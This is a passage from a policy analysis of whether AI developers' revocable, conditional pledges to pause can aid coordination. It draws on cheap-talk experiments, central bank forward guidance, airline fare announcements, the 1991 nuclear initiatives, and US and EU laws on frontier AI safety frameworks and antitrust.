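But a developer that refuses to pause alone may still be willing to pause if others do. In the two-developer game used earlier, pausing alone is the worst outcome for a developer, so one that would join a general pause will refuse to pause alone, as will one that would race whatever happened. A rival can therefore infer from the refusal only that the developer would not pause unconditionally.

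How much the admission matters depends on what the rival believed before. In the coordination problem, the rival holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other developer will. The admission changes nothing if the rival had put that chance at 10%, but it could start a race if the rival had put it at 80%. Even then, if the developer was never going to pause, the rival would have held back by mistake without the admission and ended up with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that believed the developer's promise to pause would have exploited it.

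Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. He therefore sees little harm in saying so, and thinks it would be worse to drop the promise at the last moment, because other developers would then learn that safety commitments last only until they become inconvenient.

A promise that no rival believes can still mislead staff, legislators and the public if they take it literally. Karnofsky accepts that the old policy was easy to read as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Someone who relied on it might have pushed less hard for regulation, or accepted a job while misunderstanding what the company would do.

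His reply is convincing about Anthropic's closest competitors, since they probably never counted on it to stop alone. It is less convincing about companies that were still deciding how much to promise. If a company known for caution says it would lose too much by pausing alone, others have an easy excuse to promise less.

A developer can limit that damage by also saying what would make it pause with others, as Anthropic has done. A rival that hears both statements knows it can't count on Anthropic to wait if it races ahead, but has some reason to think Anthropic would match its restraint.

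## What have non-binding announcements done in experiments and in other fields?

A statement such as "we would pause if others did" helps only if rivals act on it. Economists have tested whether people act on such statements by paying volunteers to play games with and without messages. Central banks, airlines and nuclear powers have also made announcements that nobody could enforce, and these cases provide evidence from settings with higher stakes.

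### Messages in the stag hunt

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a game in which a player who plays safe gets 800 points whatever the other does. If both cooperate, each gets 1,000, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other player will cooperate is above 80%. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pair reached the best outcome without messages. When one player could announce an intention, 53% of pairs did, and when both could, 90% did.

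When only one player sends a message, the receiver learns something about the sender, but the sender still has to guess whether the receiver believed it. When both send messages, each gets some reassurance. But in games that also offered a cooperative strategy, Cooper and colleagues found that one-way messages helped, while two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

Aumann's objection doesn't apply to the 800-point game, because a player who intends to play safe gains nothing by lying. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared it with a game to which the objection does apply, where playing safe earned 900 points if the other player cooperated and 700 if not. The 160 participants, recruited at the University of Manchester, played ten rounds, with a new opponent in each round. In half the sessions, both players first announced what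 they intended to choose.

Messages raised the share of pairs in which both players cooperated from 2% to 70% in the first game, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the second. Players promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games. When both players in a pair promised, both kept their word 93% of the time in the first game and 25% in the second.

In the second game, messages also raised the share of pairs in which only one player cooperated, from 27% to 47%. These rates imply average earnings of about 638 points a round with messages and 649 without, while everyone could have earned 700 by playing safe. Both players cooperated in more pairs when they had messages, but players were no better off on average. In the first game, messages raised average earnings from about 684 points to 886.

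Clark and colleagues tried a third game in which neither type of player had a reason to mislead the other. A player who played safe got 900 points if the other did too, and 700 if the other cooperated. Messages should have been most believable here, but slightly fewer than half were promises to cooperate, and most players settled on the safe option. Mutual cooperation gave each player only 100 points more than mutual safety, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing. These results come from a single session with messages, but they illustrate a risk for AI developers, since two companies that believe each other's announcements may only become more confident that both will race.

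Charness found talk much more effective. In his experiments, run in Barcelona with 252 people, one player in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper before choosing. Aumann's objection applied to all three of Charness's stag hunts, which required the player to be between two-thirds and seven-eighths confident that the other would cooperate. Both players cooperated 86% of the time with messages and 16% without.

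Charness also used the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' second game, and 84% of pairs cooperated, compared with 18.5% in Manchester. The Manchester players had exchanged messages simultaneously by computer. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust handwriting more, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other, but he could not tell which explanation was right. Because the same payoffs gave such different results, laboratory cooperation rates are not a reliable way to predict how AI companies would respond.

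Charness's prisoner's dilemma gave a clearer result. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative.

| Experiment | Who sends messages | Both cooperate without messages | Both cooperate with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooper and colleagues**, safe option pays a fixed amount | One player | 0% | 53% |
| **Cooper and colleagues**, same game | Both players | 0% | 90% |
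| **Clark and colleagues**, same payoffs | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| **Clark and colleagues**, Aumann's objection applies | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| **Charness**, Aumann's objection applies | One player, before choosing | 16% | 86% |
| **Charness**, prisoner's dilemma | One player, before choosing | Not tested | 2% |

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, offer an explanation of why messages work even when, by Aumann's logic, they shouldn't. They assume that people differ in how many steps ahead they think, and that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. The simplest players choose at random, so they have no reason to lie. A player who thinks one step ahead assumes the other is one of these simplest players, so believes a promise to cooperate and cooperates in response. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects to be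 believed, so promises to cooperate and does. In this model, messages help because players aren't sure how carefully the other has thought about the game. Companies that watch each other closely may have less of this doubt.

### Did the message inform the receiver or change the sender?

In most of these experiments, messages both constrained senders and informed receivers. In Charness's stag hunts, players cooperated in about 35% of their choices without messages. When senders could write a message first, they cooperated 91% of the time, probably because they expected to be believed and would do best by keeping their word if they were. Since senders usually cooperated, receivers had good reason to cooperate too.

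Charness also ran a version in which senders had to choose their move before writing the message, and receivers knew this. This comes closer to testing signalling value alone, because the message can no longer change the sender's choice, although senders might choose differently if they know a message will follow. In the same game, both players cooperated 38% of the time when the move came first, 88% when the message came first, and 13% without messages.

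Even that improvement is uncertain. The participants played in six separate groups, of which two cooperated almost always, two almost never, and two remained mixed. Charness's most cautious test, which treats each group as one observation, did not detect a difference from the results without messages, though less cautious tests did.

The message had limited value, probably because many senders who had already chosen to play safe also promised to cooperate. By his counts, 66% of them did, compared with 99% of those who had chosen to cooperate. The promise was therefore about 1.5 times as common among cooperators, the same ratio as for the loosely worded safety plan in the earlier example. Hearing it should have raised a receiver's estimate that the sender had cooperated from 47% to 57%, but with these payoffs cooperation was worthwhile only above 86%.

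The promise was hardly more informative when senders made it before choosing than when they made it afterward, since 99% of senders who went on to cooperate made it, and so did 63% of those who didn't. The main difference was that far more senders cooperated when the message came first. Charness's most impressive result is therefore mostly evidence that promises constrain the people who make them. The evidence that talk helps when the speaker has already decided what to do is much weaker. Anthropic's announcement of its first six weeks of delay resembles that weaker case, while its January decision is more like a promise made before the choice.

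### Pledges when everyone gains by holding back less

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested pledges in a social dilemma modelled on the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets and then review one another's progress. They divided 195 students into groups of five. Each student had 20 chips, five worth 10 cents and 15 worth €1, and each chip contributed earned every group member 5 cents. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily and reached zero at 100.

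Once a group had passed 50 chips, another €1 chip was worth about 45 cents to the person who contributed it, made up of 5 cents received and 40 cents from cutting the chance of losing €20 by two percentage points. The five members together gained €2.25, so the group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each member did better by keeping their €1 chips.

Each group first chose a target. Members then pledged contributions, and after that they contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment. Barrett (2015), in *Design of a Climate Agreement*, gives the average results for each group of five. The last column is calculated from these averages.

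| When members graded one another | Target | Pledged | Contributed | Contributions as a share of pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 84 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 78% |
| **After pledging** | 95.2 | 90 | 64.2 | 71% |
| **Between the two stages** | 88.2 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 76% |
| **At the end** | 96.7 | 91.5 | 69 | 75% |

Review increased pledges by 9 to 17 chips, but contributions by only 5 to 11. None of the increases in contributions was statistically significant at the usual level, but with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The largest increase in contributions, if it was real, would have reduced the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%.

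The grades may also have discouraged ambition. When members graded one another between the stages, they considered contributions and ignored pledges. When they graded at the end, members who had pledged more tended to get worse grades than others who had contributed the same amount. A developer that cares about its reputation could likewise publish a modest plan that it is sure to exceed.

Players expected about half a chip more from the other members of their group for each extra chip those members pledged on average. They also tended to contribute about 0.8 of a chip more themselves for each extra chip they expected from the others. This pattern is consistent with pledges working as signals, but it's only a correlation, because Barrett and Dannenberg didn't assign pledges at random. Every group made pledges, so the experiment can't show whether pledging was better than staying silent.

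A few uncooperative members did a lot of damage. In the 11 most successful groups, only one person contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that collected 50 chips or fewer averaged 1.7 such people, and other members responded by cutting their contributions in the second stage. This fits Karnofsky's worry that one or two determined racers could undo everyone else's restraint.

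### Promises that were easy to keep

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) included groups that made no pledges. In the experiment, 371 participants in Singapore played 18 rounds in groups of three. Each person chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Producing more earned them more but raised everyone's risk of a disaster, which wiped out a person's earnings for that round. A group did best if each member produced 19.2 units, whereas purely self-interested players would each produce 25.8.

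After three ordinary rounds, some groups could pledge limits on their production, vote on them and choose whether to join the resulting agreement. About 85% of participants joined, and they stayed within their limits 90% of the time. Yet average production was 23.6 units with pledges and 23.5 without.

The pledges required almost no reduction in production. The average limit was 25.4 units, above average production, and only a third of the pledges from people who joined were below what that person had produced in the first three rounds. These participants kept their promises without changing what they did, and their promises gave the others no reason to produce less.

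Adding fines for exceeding a pledge raised compliance to 98%, but production still didn't fall, because people could avoid the fines by pledging high limits or not joining. In a version with both fines and peer ratings, only 13% of the pledges were ambitious. This supports the complaint that companies put less into a safety document when they expect a state to enforce it.

Del Ponte and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that non-binding pledges had generally failed to increase cooperation in social dilemmas. Free conversation has worked better. Private talks between developers might therefore achieve more than published statements, but outsiders could not check them and competition authorities would be more suspicious of them.

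All these experiments used small sums, and most participants were students. Participants knew the payoffs exactly and usually couldn't identify their partners, whereas AI companies are uncertain about their payoffs and know their rivals well. The experiments are most useful for comparing one kind of game or message with another. Talk consistently increased cooperation more when people mainly feared being left to cooperate alone than when they would have gained by cheating.

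### Central banks' forward guidance

Central banks set a short-term interest rate, but the cost of a mortgage or business loan depends on what people expect that rate to be over the coming years. A central bank can therefore influence borrowing today by announcing what it intends to do later, even though nobody can force it to follow through. This practice is known as forward guidance.

In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012), Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans and two colleagues distinguished two kinds of central bank guidance. "Delphic" guidance, named after the Greek oracle, is a forecast of the economy and of how the bank will probably respond. It works by giving people information. "Odyssean" guidance is a promise that is supposed to constrain the bank later, when it may wish it hadn't made the promise. It is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to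 the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

Suppose a central bank announces that it will keep its rate near zero for two years. Investors could take this as a forecast or as a promise, and expected interest rates fall either way. If they take it as a forecast, they learn that the bank thinks the economy will stay weak, so they lower their expectations of growth and inflation. If they take it as a promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovers, they should raise those expectations, because borrowing will stay cheap for longer than it otherwise would.

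Economists can therefore use other prices and forecasts to work out which message people heard. They measure how interest-rate futures move around an announcement, often within about half an hour, so that little other news can interfere. Then they look at how share prices, expected inflation or economists' forecasts changed.

Campbell and colleagues found that statements by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed expected interest rates and bond yields. But when a statement pointed to unexpectedly high future rates, private forecasters tended to lower their unemployment forecasts, although higher rates alone should have made them raise those forecasts. They apparently took the statement as good news about the economy, so at least part of the guidance was Delphic, meaning that it conveyed a forecast rather than a commitment.

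Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson later proposed a different explanation. The Federal Reserve and private forecasters may both have been reacting to economic news that was already public, in which case the forecasters may have learned little from the statement. If economists still disagree after decades of announcements and minute-by-minute market data, a handful of AI safety plans will be much harder to interpret.

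The Federal Reserve has also published a precise conditional plan. In December 2012, it said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, projected inflation was no higher than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. It replaced this plan with vaguer guidance in March 2014, as unemployment approached the threshold, and first raised its rate in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%. It kept to the plan, because 6.5% was only a minimum condition for considering an increase. Anyone who treated 6.5% as a trigger would have expected higher rates much too early.

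Anyone could check the Federal Reserve's unemployment condition, since a separate government agency publishes the figures. Most of Anthropic's promises about competitors lack a comparable measure. The Federal Reserve was also addressing borrowers and employers, who want to know what interest rates will be and who, unlike rival AI developers, can't gain a lead over it by exploiting its restraint. Forward guidance is therefore good evidence that revocable statements can change expectations, but weaker evidence that they can slow a rival.

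### Airlines' advance fare announcements

US airlines announced fare increases to direct competitors in a form they could revoke. They sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which distributed them to other airlines and to travel agents' booking systems. An airline could enter a higher fare that would take effect a few weeks later, and it lost no customers in the meantime because nobody had to pay the new price yet. It let the increase take effect if its rivals announced the same one, and otherwise it could withdraw the increase or try a smaller one.

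In December 1992, the US Department of Justice sued the publishing company and eight large airlines, alleging that they had used these notices to negotiate prices, sometimes over several rounds. Airlines had attached end dates to discounts, which let a rival see that a cheap fare would disappear if the rival withdrew its own. Codes attached to the fares could link routes, so an airline could offer to stop undercutting a rival on one route if the rival did the same on another.

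Each airline's announcement worked as an unwritten conditional plan to raise its fare if the others did. The airlines were in a social dilemma, because each could win customers by undercutting the rest, but they dealt with one another every day and could see every fare. As an invented example, say undercutting earns an airline an extra $1 million a day until its rivals respond, and the price war that follows costs it $3 million. The airline gains $4 million if its rivals take a week to respond, but loses $2 million if they respond the next day. Quick detection can therefore give companies a reason to keep to a revocable plan, even when each would like to cheat.

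Two airlines settled when the case began, and the remaining defendants settled in 1994. The settlement prohibited them, with some exceptions, from announcing start dates for new fares or end dates for existing ones, and from using codes to link fares. Airlines could still raise a fare immediately and reverse the increase if no other airline matched it. Some did this at weekends, when they sold few tickets.

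In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010), Amalia Miller found that fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement. If the announcements had been essential to keeping fares high, fares should have stayed low once the airlines could no longer make the announcements. Perhaps the airlines were careful while investigators were watching and then found other ways to coordinate. Shifts in costs and demand could also explain some of these changes, so her results don't establish how much the announcements had mattered.

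The airline case is a reason not to credit a published plan with everything that happens after it, because companies that meet often and can see one another's actions may coordinate without one. Coordination can also harm outsiders, as it did when the airlines succeeded at passengers' expense. A coordinated delay in AI could protect the public, but the companies taking part might also use it to avoid competition.

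### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

The nearest precedent for mutual restraint without a treaty is a set of pledges called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. On 27 September 1991, US President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not make the US steps conditional on its response.

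Eight days later, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed and extended them in January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up. By comparison, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which limited long-range weapons, had taken nine years to negotiate.

Both sides carried out large withdrawals. By May 1992, tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics were back in Russia, and in July Bush announced that the United States had brought home its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons. The US pledge had not covered nuclear bombs carried by aircraft, and the United States kept some of these in Europe.

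Bush's announcement very probably affected the timing and content of Gorbachev's, because the reply came so quickly and covered many of the same weapons. But the Soviet Union might have removed those weapons anyway. A failed coup in August had raised fears about who controlled them, and both governments wanted them in fewer and safer places. The United States also had less use for short-range weapons in Europe after Germany reunified and the Warsaw Pact dissolved. The initiatives therefore show that revocable pledges can work quickly when both sides already want much the same thing, but they are weaker evidence of how pledges would affect a developer that wants to win.

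The pledges included no inspections. Each side could observe some changes at bases and on ships, but neither could count the warheads in the other's storage sites or confirm their destruction. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 weapons to almost 22,000, so even a full list of later reductions would not have shown how many remained.

The two sides were still arguing about the pledges in 2004, when a US official said that Russia had not completely fulfilled them. Russia's foreign ministry replied that Russia had carried out almost all the reductions and that these had been gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. A treaty would have given both sides an agreed text and a way to check compliance, though it might not have prevented cheating.

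### What AI developers can and cannot see

In all three cases, the parties expected to keep dealing with each other, and others could see at least some of what they did. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

| | How often the parties act | What others can see | What others cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward guidance** | At about eight scheduled meetings a year | The interest rate, immediately | What the bank will decide next |
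| **Airline fares** | Daily | Published fares, usually within a day | How long an airline would tolerate undercutting |
| **Nuclear initiatives** | One main exchange within a long relationship | Some withdrawals from bases and ships | Warheads in storage and whether they were destroyed |
| **AI development** | A new frontier model every few months | Public releases and some of their safeguards | The start of a training run, internal use and security |

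AI companies interact repeatedly, but they may get only one chance at their most important decisions. If an airline trusts a rival not to cut fares and the rival does, the airline loses some sales but can match the lower fare the next day. If an AI developer delays a training run by two months while a rival secretly continues, it may not find out until the rival releases its model. The developer can't recover those two months, and if AI systems speed up research on their successors, the rival's lead may grow.

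Releases resemble airline fares more closely, because rivals can see them and respond within days or weeks. A plan to test a model for an extra two weeks before releasing it is therefore better suited to this kind of coordination than a plan to delay training. Even then, a company could keep its promise to the public while using the unreleased model to speed up its own research.

Training runs and internal use of AI models, like warheads in storage, are hard to observe from outside, so rivals mostly have to rely on the owner's word. Evidence from airlines and central banks will therefore overstate what published plans can achieve in AI until auditors or embedded evaluators can show rivals what is happening.

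## What can regulators do with a published plan?

A government can demand evidence about a developer's training runs and internal use, and punish the developer for lying, whereas rivals mostly have to take its word. Regulators can also learn from a published plan what developers think is feasible, use it as a model for a law, or hold the developer to it.

### Learning what developers think is feasible

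A legislator who wants to require a safeguard needs to know whether anyone can build it and what it would cost. Anthropic gave some answers when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable, but thought a company might be unable to meet the policy's higher standards alone. It cited RAND's view that protecting model weights from the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. A legislator could infer that companies can realistically comply now with a law requiring something like ASL-3, but would need government help to comply with one requiring the highest level of security.

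Anthropic's experience also suggests that a law that applied only once someone had proved a model dangerous could take effect too late. Anthropic's models came close to some of its capability thresholds, and it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. Quick tests no longer showed that the biological risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

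Companies that expect legislators to require whatever they call feasible have a reason to call expensive safeguards infeasible. Safeguards that a company has already adopted are better evidence of what is feasible, and they make it harder for other companies to claim that the same measures are impossible.

Legislators can use a conditional plan to see which rules a company says it would accept if its rivals had to follow them too. Past conduct can't show them this. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are a list of such rules, and the company says its Risk Reports will discuss any gaps between those recommendations and its own protections. But a company risks little by recommending a rule that it doesn't expect to pass.

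### Copying a practice into law

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Two years later, legislators wrote in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice but that some reported too little, so the law required large developers to publish one. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

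Other states have followed California. New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and then amended it to bring it closer to California's law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

California and New York turned the practice of publishing a framework into a legal requirement but left the contents largely to developers, who still choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards. Neither state requires a developer to delay training or match a careful competitor's precautions.

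It is hard to say how much the voluntary frameworks contributed to these laws. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same state senator. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of document most of them already had. This fits Karnofsky's impression that it is much easier to require what developers already do. But SB 53 also had lower penalties and drew on an expert group's recommendations, so the existing frameworks weren't its only advantage.

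### Holding a developer to its own words

A law can make a developer's published plan binding. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. Under section 22757.15, only the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty against a developer that doesn't follow its framework.

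New York's duties are nearly the same as California's. The amending bill, as introduced in January (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", words that California's law doesn't include. It also lets a new state office consider further publication requirements.

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those extra duties. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined to in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

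Companies that sign give their full framework to the European Commission's AI Office but publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The framework must also estimate when the company expects to build a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. That estimate could be more useful to a regulator than a general promise to be careful.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
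|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must publish a framework** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories with the most advanced models, which publish a summary where needed |
| **Must the developer follow it?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the code |
| **Notice of important changes** | New text and reasons published within 30 days | Same | Updated framework sent to the AI Office within five business days |
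| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover |
| **Position in December 2026** | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August |

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives the enforcement date. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the frameworks that companies submit.

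The American penalties are small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, whereas a fine of 3% of its revenue would be $600 million. California cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Legislature's analysis, and New York's amendment lowered its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. For a company deciding whether to delay a profitable model, the lawsuit and bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

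A developer can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it. Both states let a company publish a revised framework up to 30 days after making the change, so a rival that relied on the old text could find out a month late. Anthropic's own rule is stricter and requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

### Do conditional plans and public goals count?

California law defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A plan to delay training until certain safeguards are ready could fit that definition, and so could a promise to match competitors' protections. But none of the ten required subjects concerns competitors, so a developer can leave out plans that depend on them. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.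 A gradual shift in the global balance of power, which Anthropic's policy covers, probably wouldn't qualify.

Anthropic addresses these laws in public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If that is the only framework it has to follow, California can't penalise it for breaking the promises about competitors in its RSP, missing a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, or starting to train in January with safeguards it considers inadequate. The attorney general could argue that the RSP is also a framework, since the legal definition doesn't depend on a document's title. A court might accept this, but a company could reply that it clearly identified which document it wrote to comply with the law.

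Even a victory on that point might achieve little, because Anthropic's promises about competitors leave most of the judgement to Anthropic, and its roadmap allows it to miss its goals. A sentence such as "We will not start training before 1 March" would be much easier to enforce, if a developer were willing to put it in its legal framework.

### When does a broken promise become a misleading statement?

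California bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This ban is broader than the duty to follow a framework. It isn't limited to legally required documents, so it could apply to the RSP, a chief executive's essay or an interview. It doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's bill has the same ban and exception.

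The exception protects a company that sincerely announces a plan and later changes its mind, but it wouldn't protect one that announced a delay it never meant to observe. A prosecutor would need evidence of what the company intended, perhaps from internal messages, which makes such a case harder to prove than one about a false factual claim.

| What the company does | Has it failed to follow its framework? | Has it made a misleading statement? |
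|---|---|---|
| **Skips a test that its legal framework requires** | Yes | Only if it also says or implies that it ran the test |
| **Drops a sincere promise from a separate voluntary policy** | Probably not | Probably not |
| **Announces a safety delay that it never intends to observe** | Probably not, if the plan is outside its legal framework | Yes, if a prosecutor can prove it |
| **Says it has paused training for safety reasons when it hasn't** | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes |

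Federal law may also apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC has used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises. Customers rely on those promises when they hand over their data, but it would be harder to show that they bought a chatbot because its maker had promised to match a competitor's safeguards. Publicly traded companies must also avoid misleading investors, although securities law gives some protection to forecasts that come with proper warnings.

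The law on deception mostly leaves companies free to revoke their published plans. It can still make the plans more informative, because a company takes a legal risk if it publishes a plan it never means to carry out. That risk could discourage racing developers from copying a cautious developer's plan. The effect is probably small for now, because the penalties are low and intent is hard to prove.

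### Will developers publish less?

If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. A vague commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to violate. The ban on misleading statements could also lead companies to say less elsewhere. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies would find it safest to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This worry is reasonable, though the exception for good faith weakens it.

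The laws also push developers to make their plans more specific. The law firm ZwillGen advised developers that they might need to add detail to their existing safety protocols to satisfy SB 53. For example, a company that had published nothing on internal use of its models now has to address it.

In February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, Anthropic published a roadmap that it says gives much more detail than existing laws require. This is some evidence that companies won't simply stop disclosing their plans. But Anthropic kept the roadmap's goals outside its compliance framework, and OpenAI also keeps practices that go beyond the law in a separate document. Both examples suggest that companies move their ambitious plans to documents that the law doesn't enforce.

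Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and both had other reasons to rewrite their policies. Better evidence would come from checking whether frameworks became more or less specific after each law took effect.

Legislators have also reduced what the public sees. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. In the final version, developers instead send summaries to the state, which keeps them confidential. This may have made developers more willing to be frank with the state, but it also prevents rivals from learning anything from the summaries.

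A regulator that wants ambitious plans could leave them voluntary and enforce only a minimum standard. Companies would then have less reason to weaken their goals, and falsely claiming to have met one could still be illegal. But nobody could make companies carry out the parts of their plans that go beyond the minimum.

### When could a public plan look like collusion?

A plan to slow down can also draw the attention of antitrust regulators, because it restricts what a company will sell. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the test under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, as whether competitors have agreed to restrain trade. A company that pauses on its own hasn't agreed to anything. Courts have also held that companies don't break this law merely by watching and adapting to one another.

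Felstead thinks the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful project could count as a unilateral decision. But OpenAI also promises to start assisting the project, which would presumably need the other developer's consent. Working out the details together might be enough to create an illegal agreement to restrict output.

Public announcements can also serve as negotiations, as the US government alleged in the airline fare case. The FTC went further in 2006, alleging that Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, had invited its only rival to collude. On a call with investors, Valassis had described how it would raise its prices, and how it would go back to cutting them if the rival kept competing for its customers. The FTC didn't claim that the rival had accepted. Valassis settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

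Anthropic's decision to delay a training run for its own reasons looks safe by these standards. Its statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same is closer to an invitation, but contains no dates or terms. A plan would be riskiest if the developer named its competitors, set a start date and asked for a reply, but these details would also make it most useful for coordination. A developer could probably reduce the risk by addressing its plan to regulators, explaining the safety reasons and leaving out prices.

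A good motive may not protect a company from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by dangerous test results, because the people at risk include many who never dealt with the company. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

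He proposes several ways to reduce this uncertainty:

- **Research law.** Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition. It currently excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.
- **Information sharing.** Congress could exempt exchanges of information about the risks of frontier models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
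- **Guidance.** The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They could issue new ones that cover AI safety, and by June 2026 they had opened an inquiry into doing so. Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits.
- **Advance review.** Developers could describe a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

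A law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, and he opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

In September 2026, the leading companies disagreed about how urgent antitrust relief was. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei wanted the US government to give frontier developers antitrust waivers as part of a plan for common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

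They may both be right, because they were describing different things. A company can admit outside evaluators or delay its own model without a waiver, but companies that want to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI may need one. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver. He has a commercial interest in keeping larger rivals from setting the rules, but those rivals also have a commercial interest in setting them. A waiver that required a regulator to approve each agreement and publish its terms would answer part of his objection.

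### What regulators could learn privately

Developers could avoid some of these problems by giving sensitive plans to a government instead of publishing them. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests disclosing details such as when training will start and end, how much computing power it will use, what the model should be able to do, and how long outside testers will have. Governments could then prepare their cyber defences, and testers could have staff ready when the model was finished.

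Regulators could also check these figures against one another. Suppose a company says it will use 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of their capacity for 90 days. That comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and the run would pass the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws after about 29 days. If the company had said that its model would stay below the threshold, the regulator would know to ask more questions. After training, the regulator could compare what the company did with its plan.

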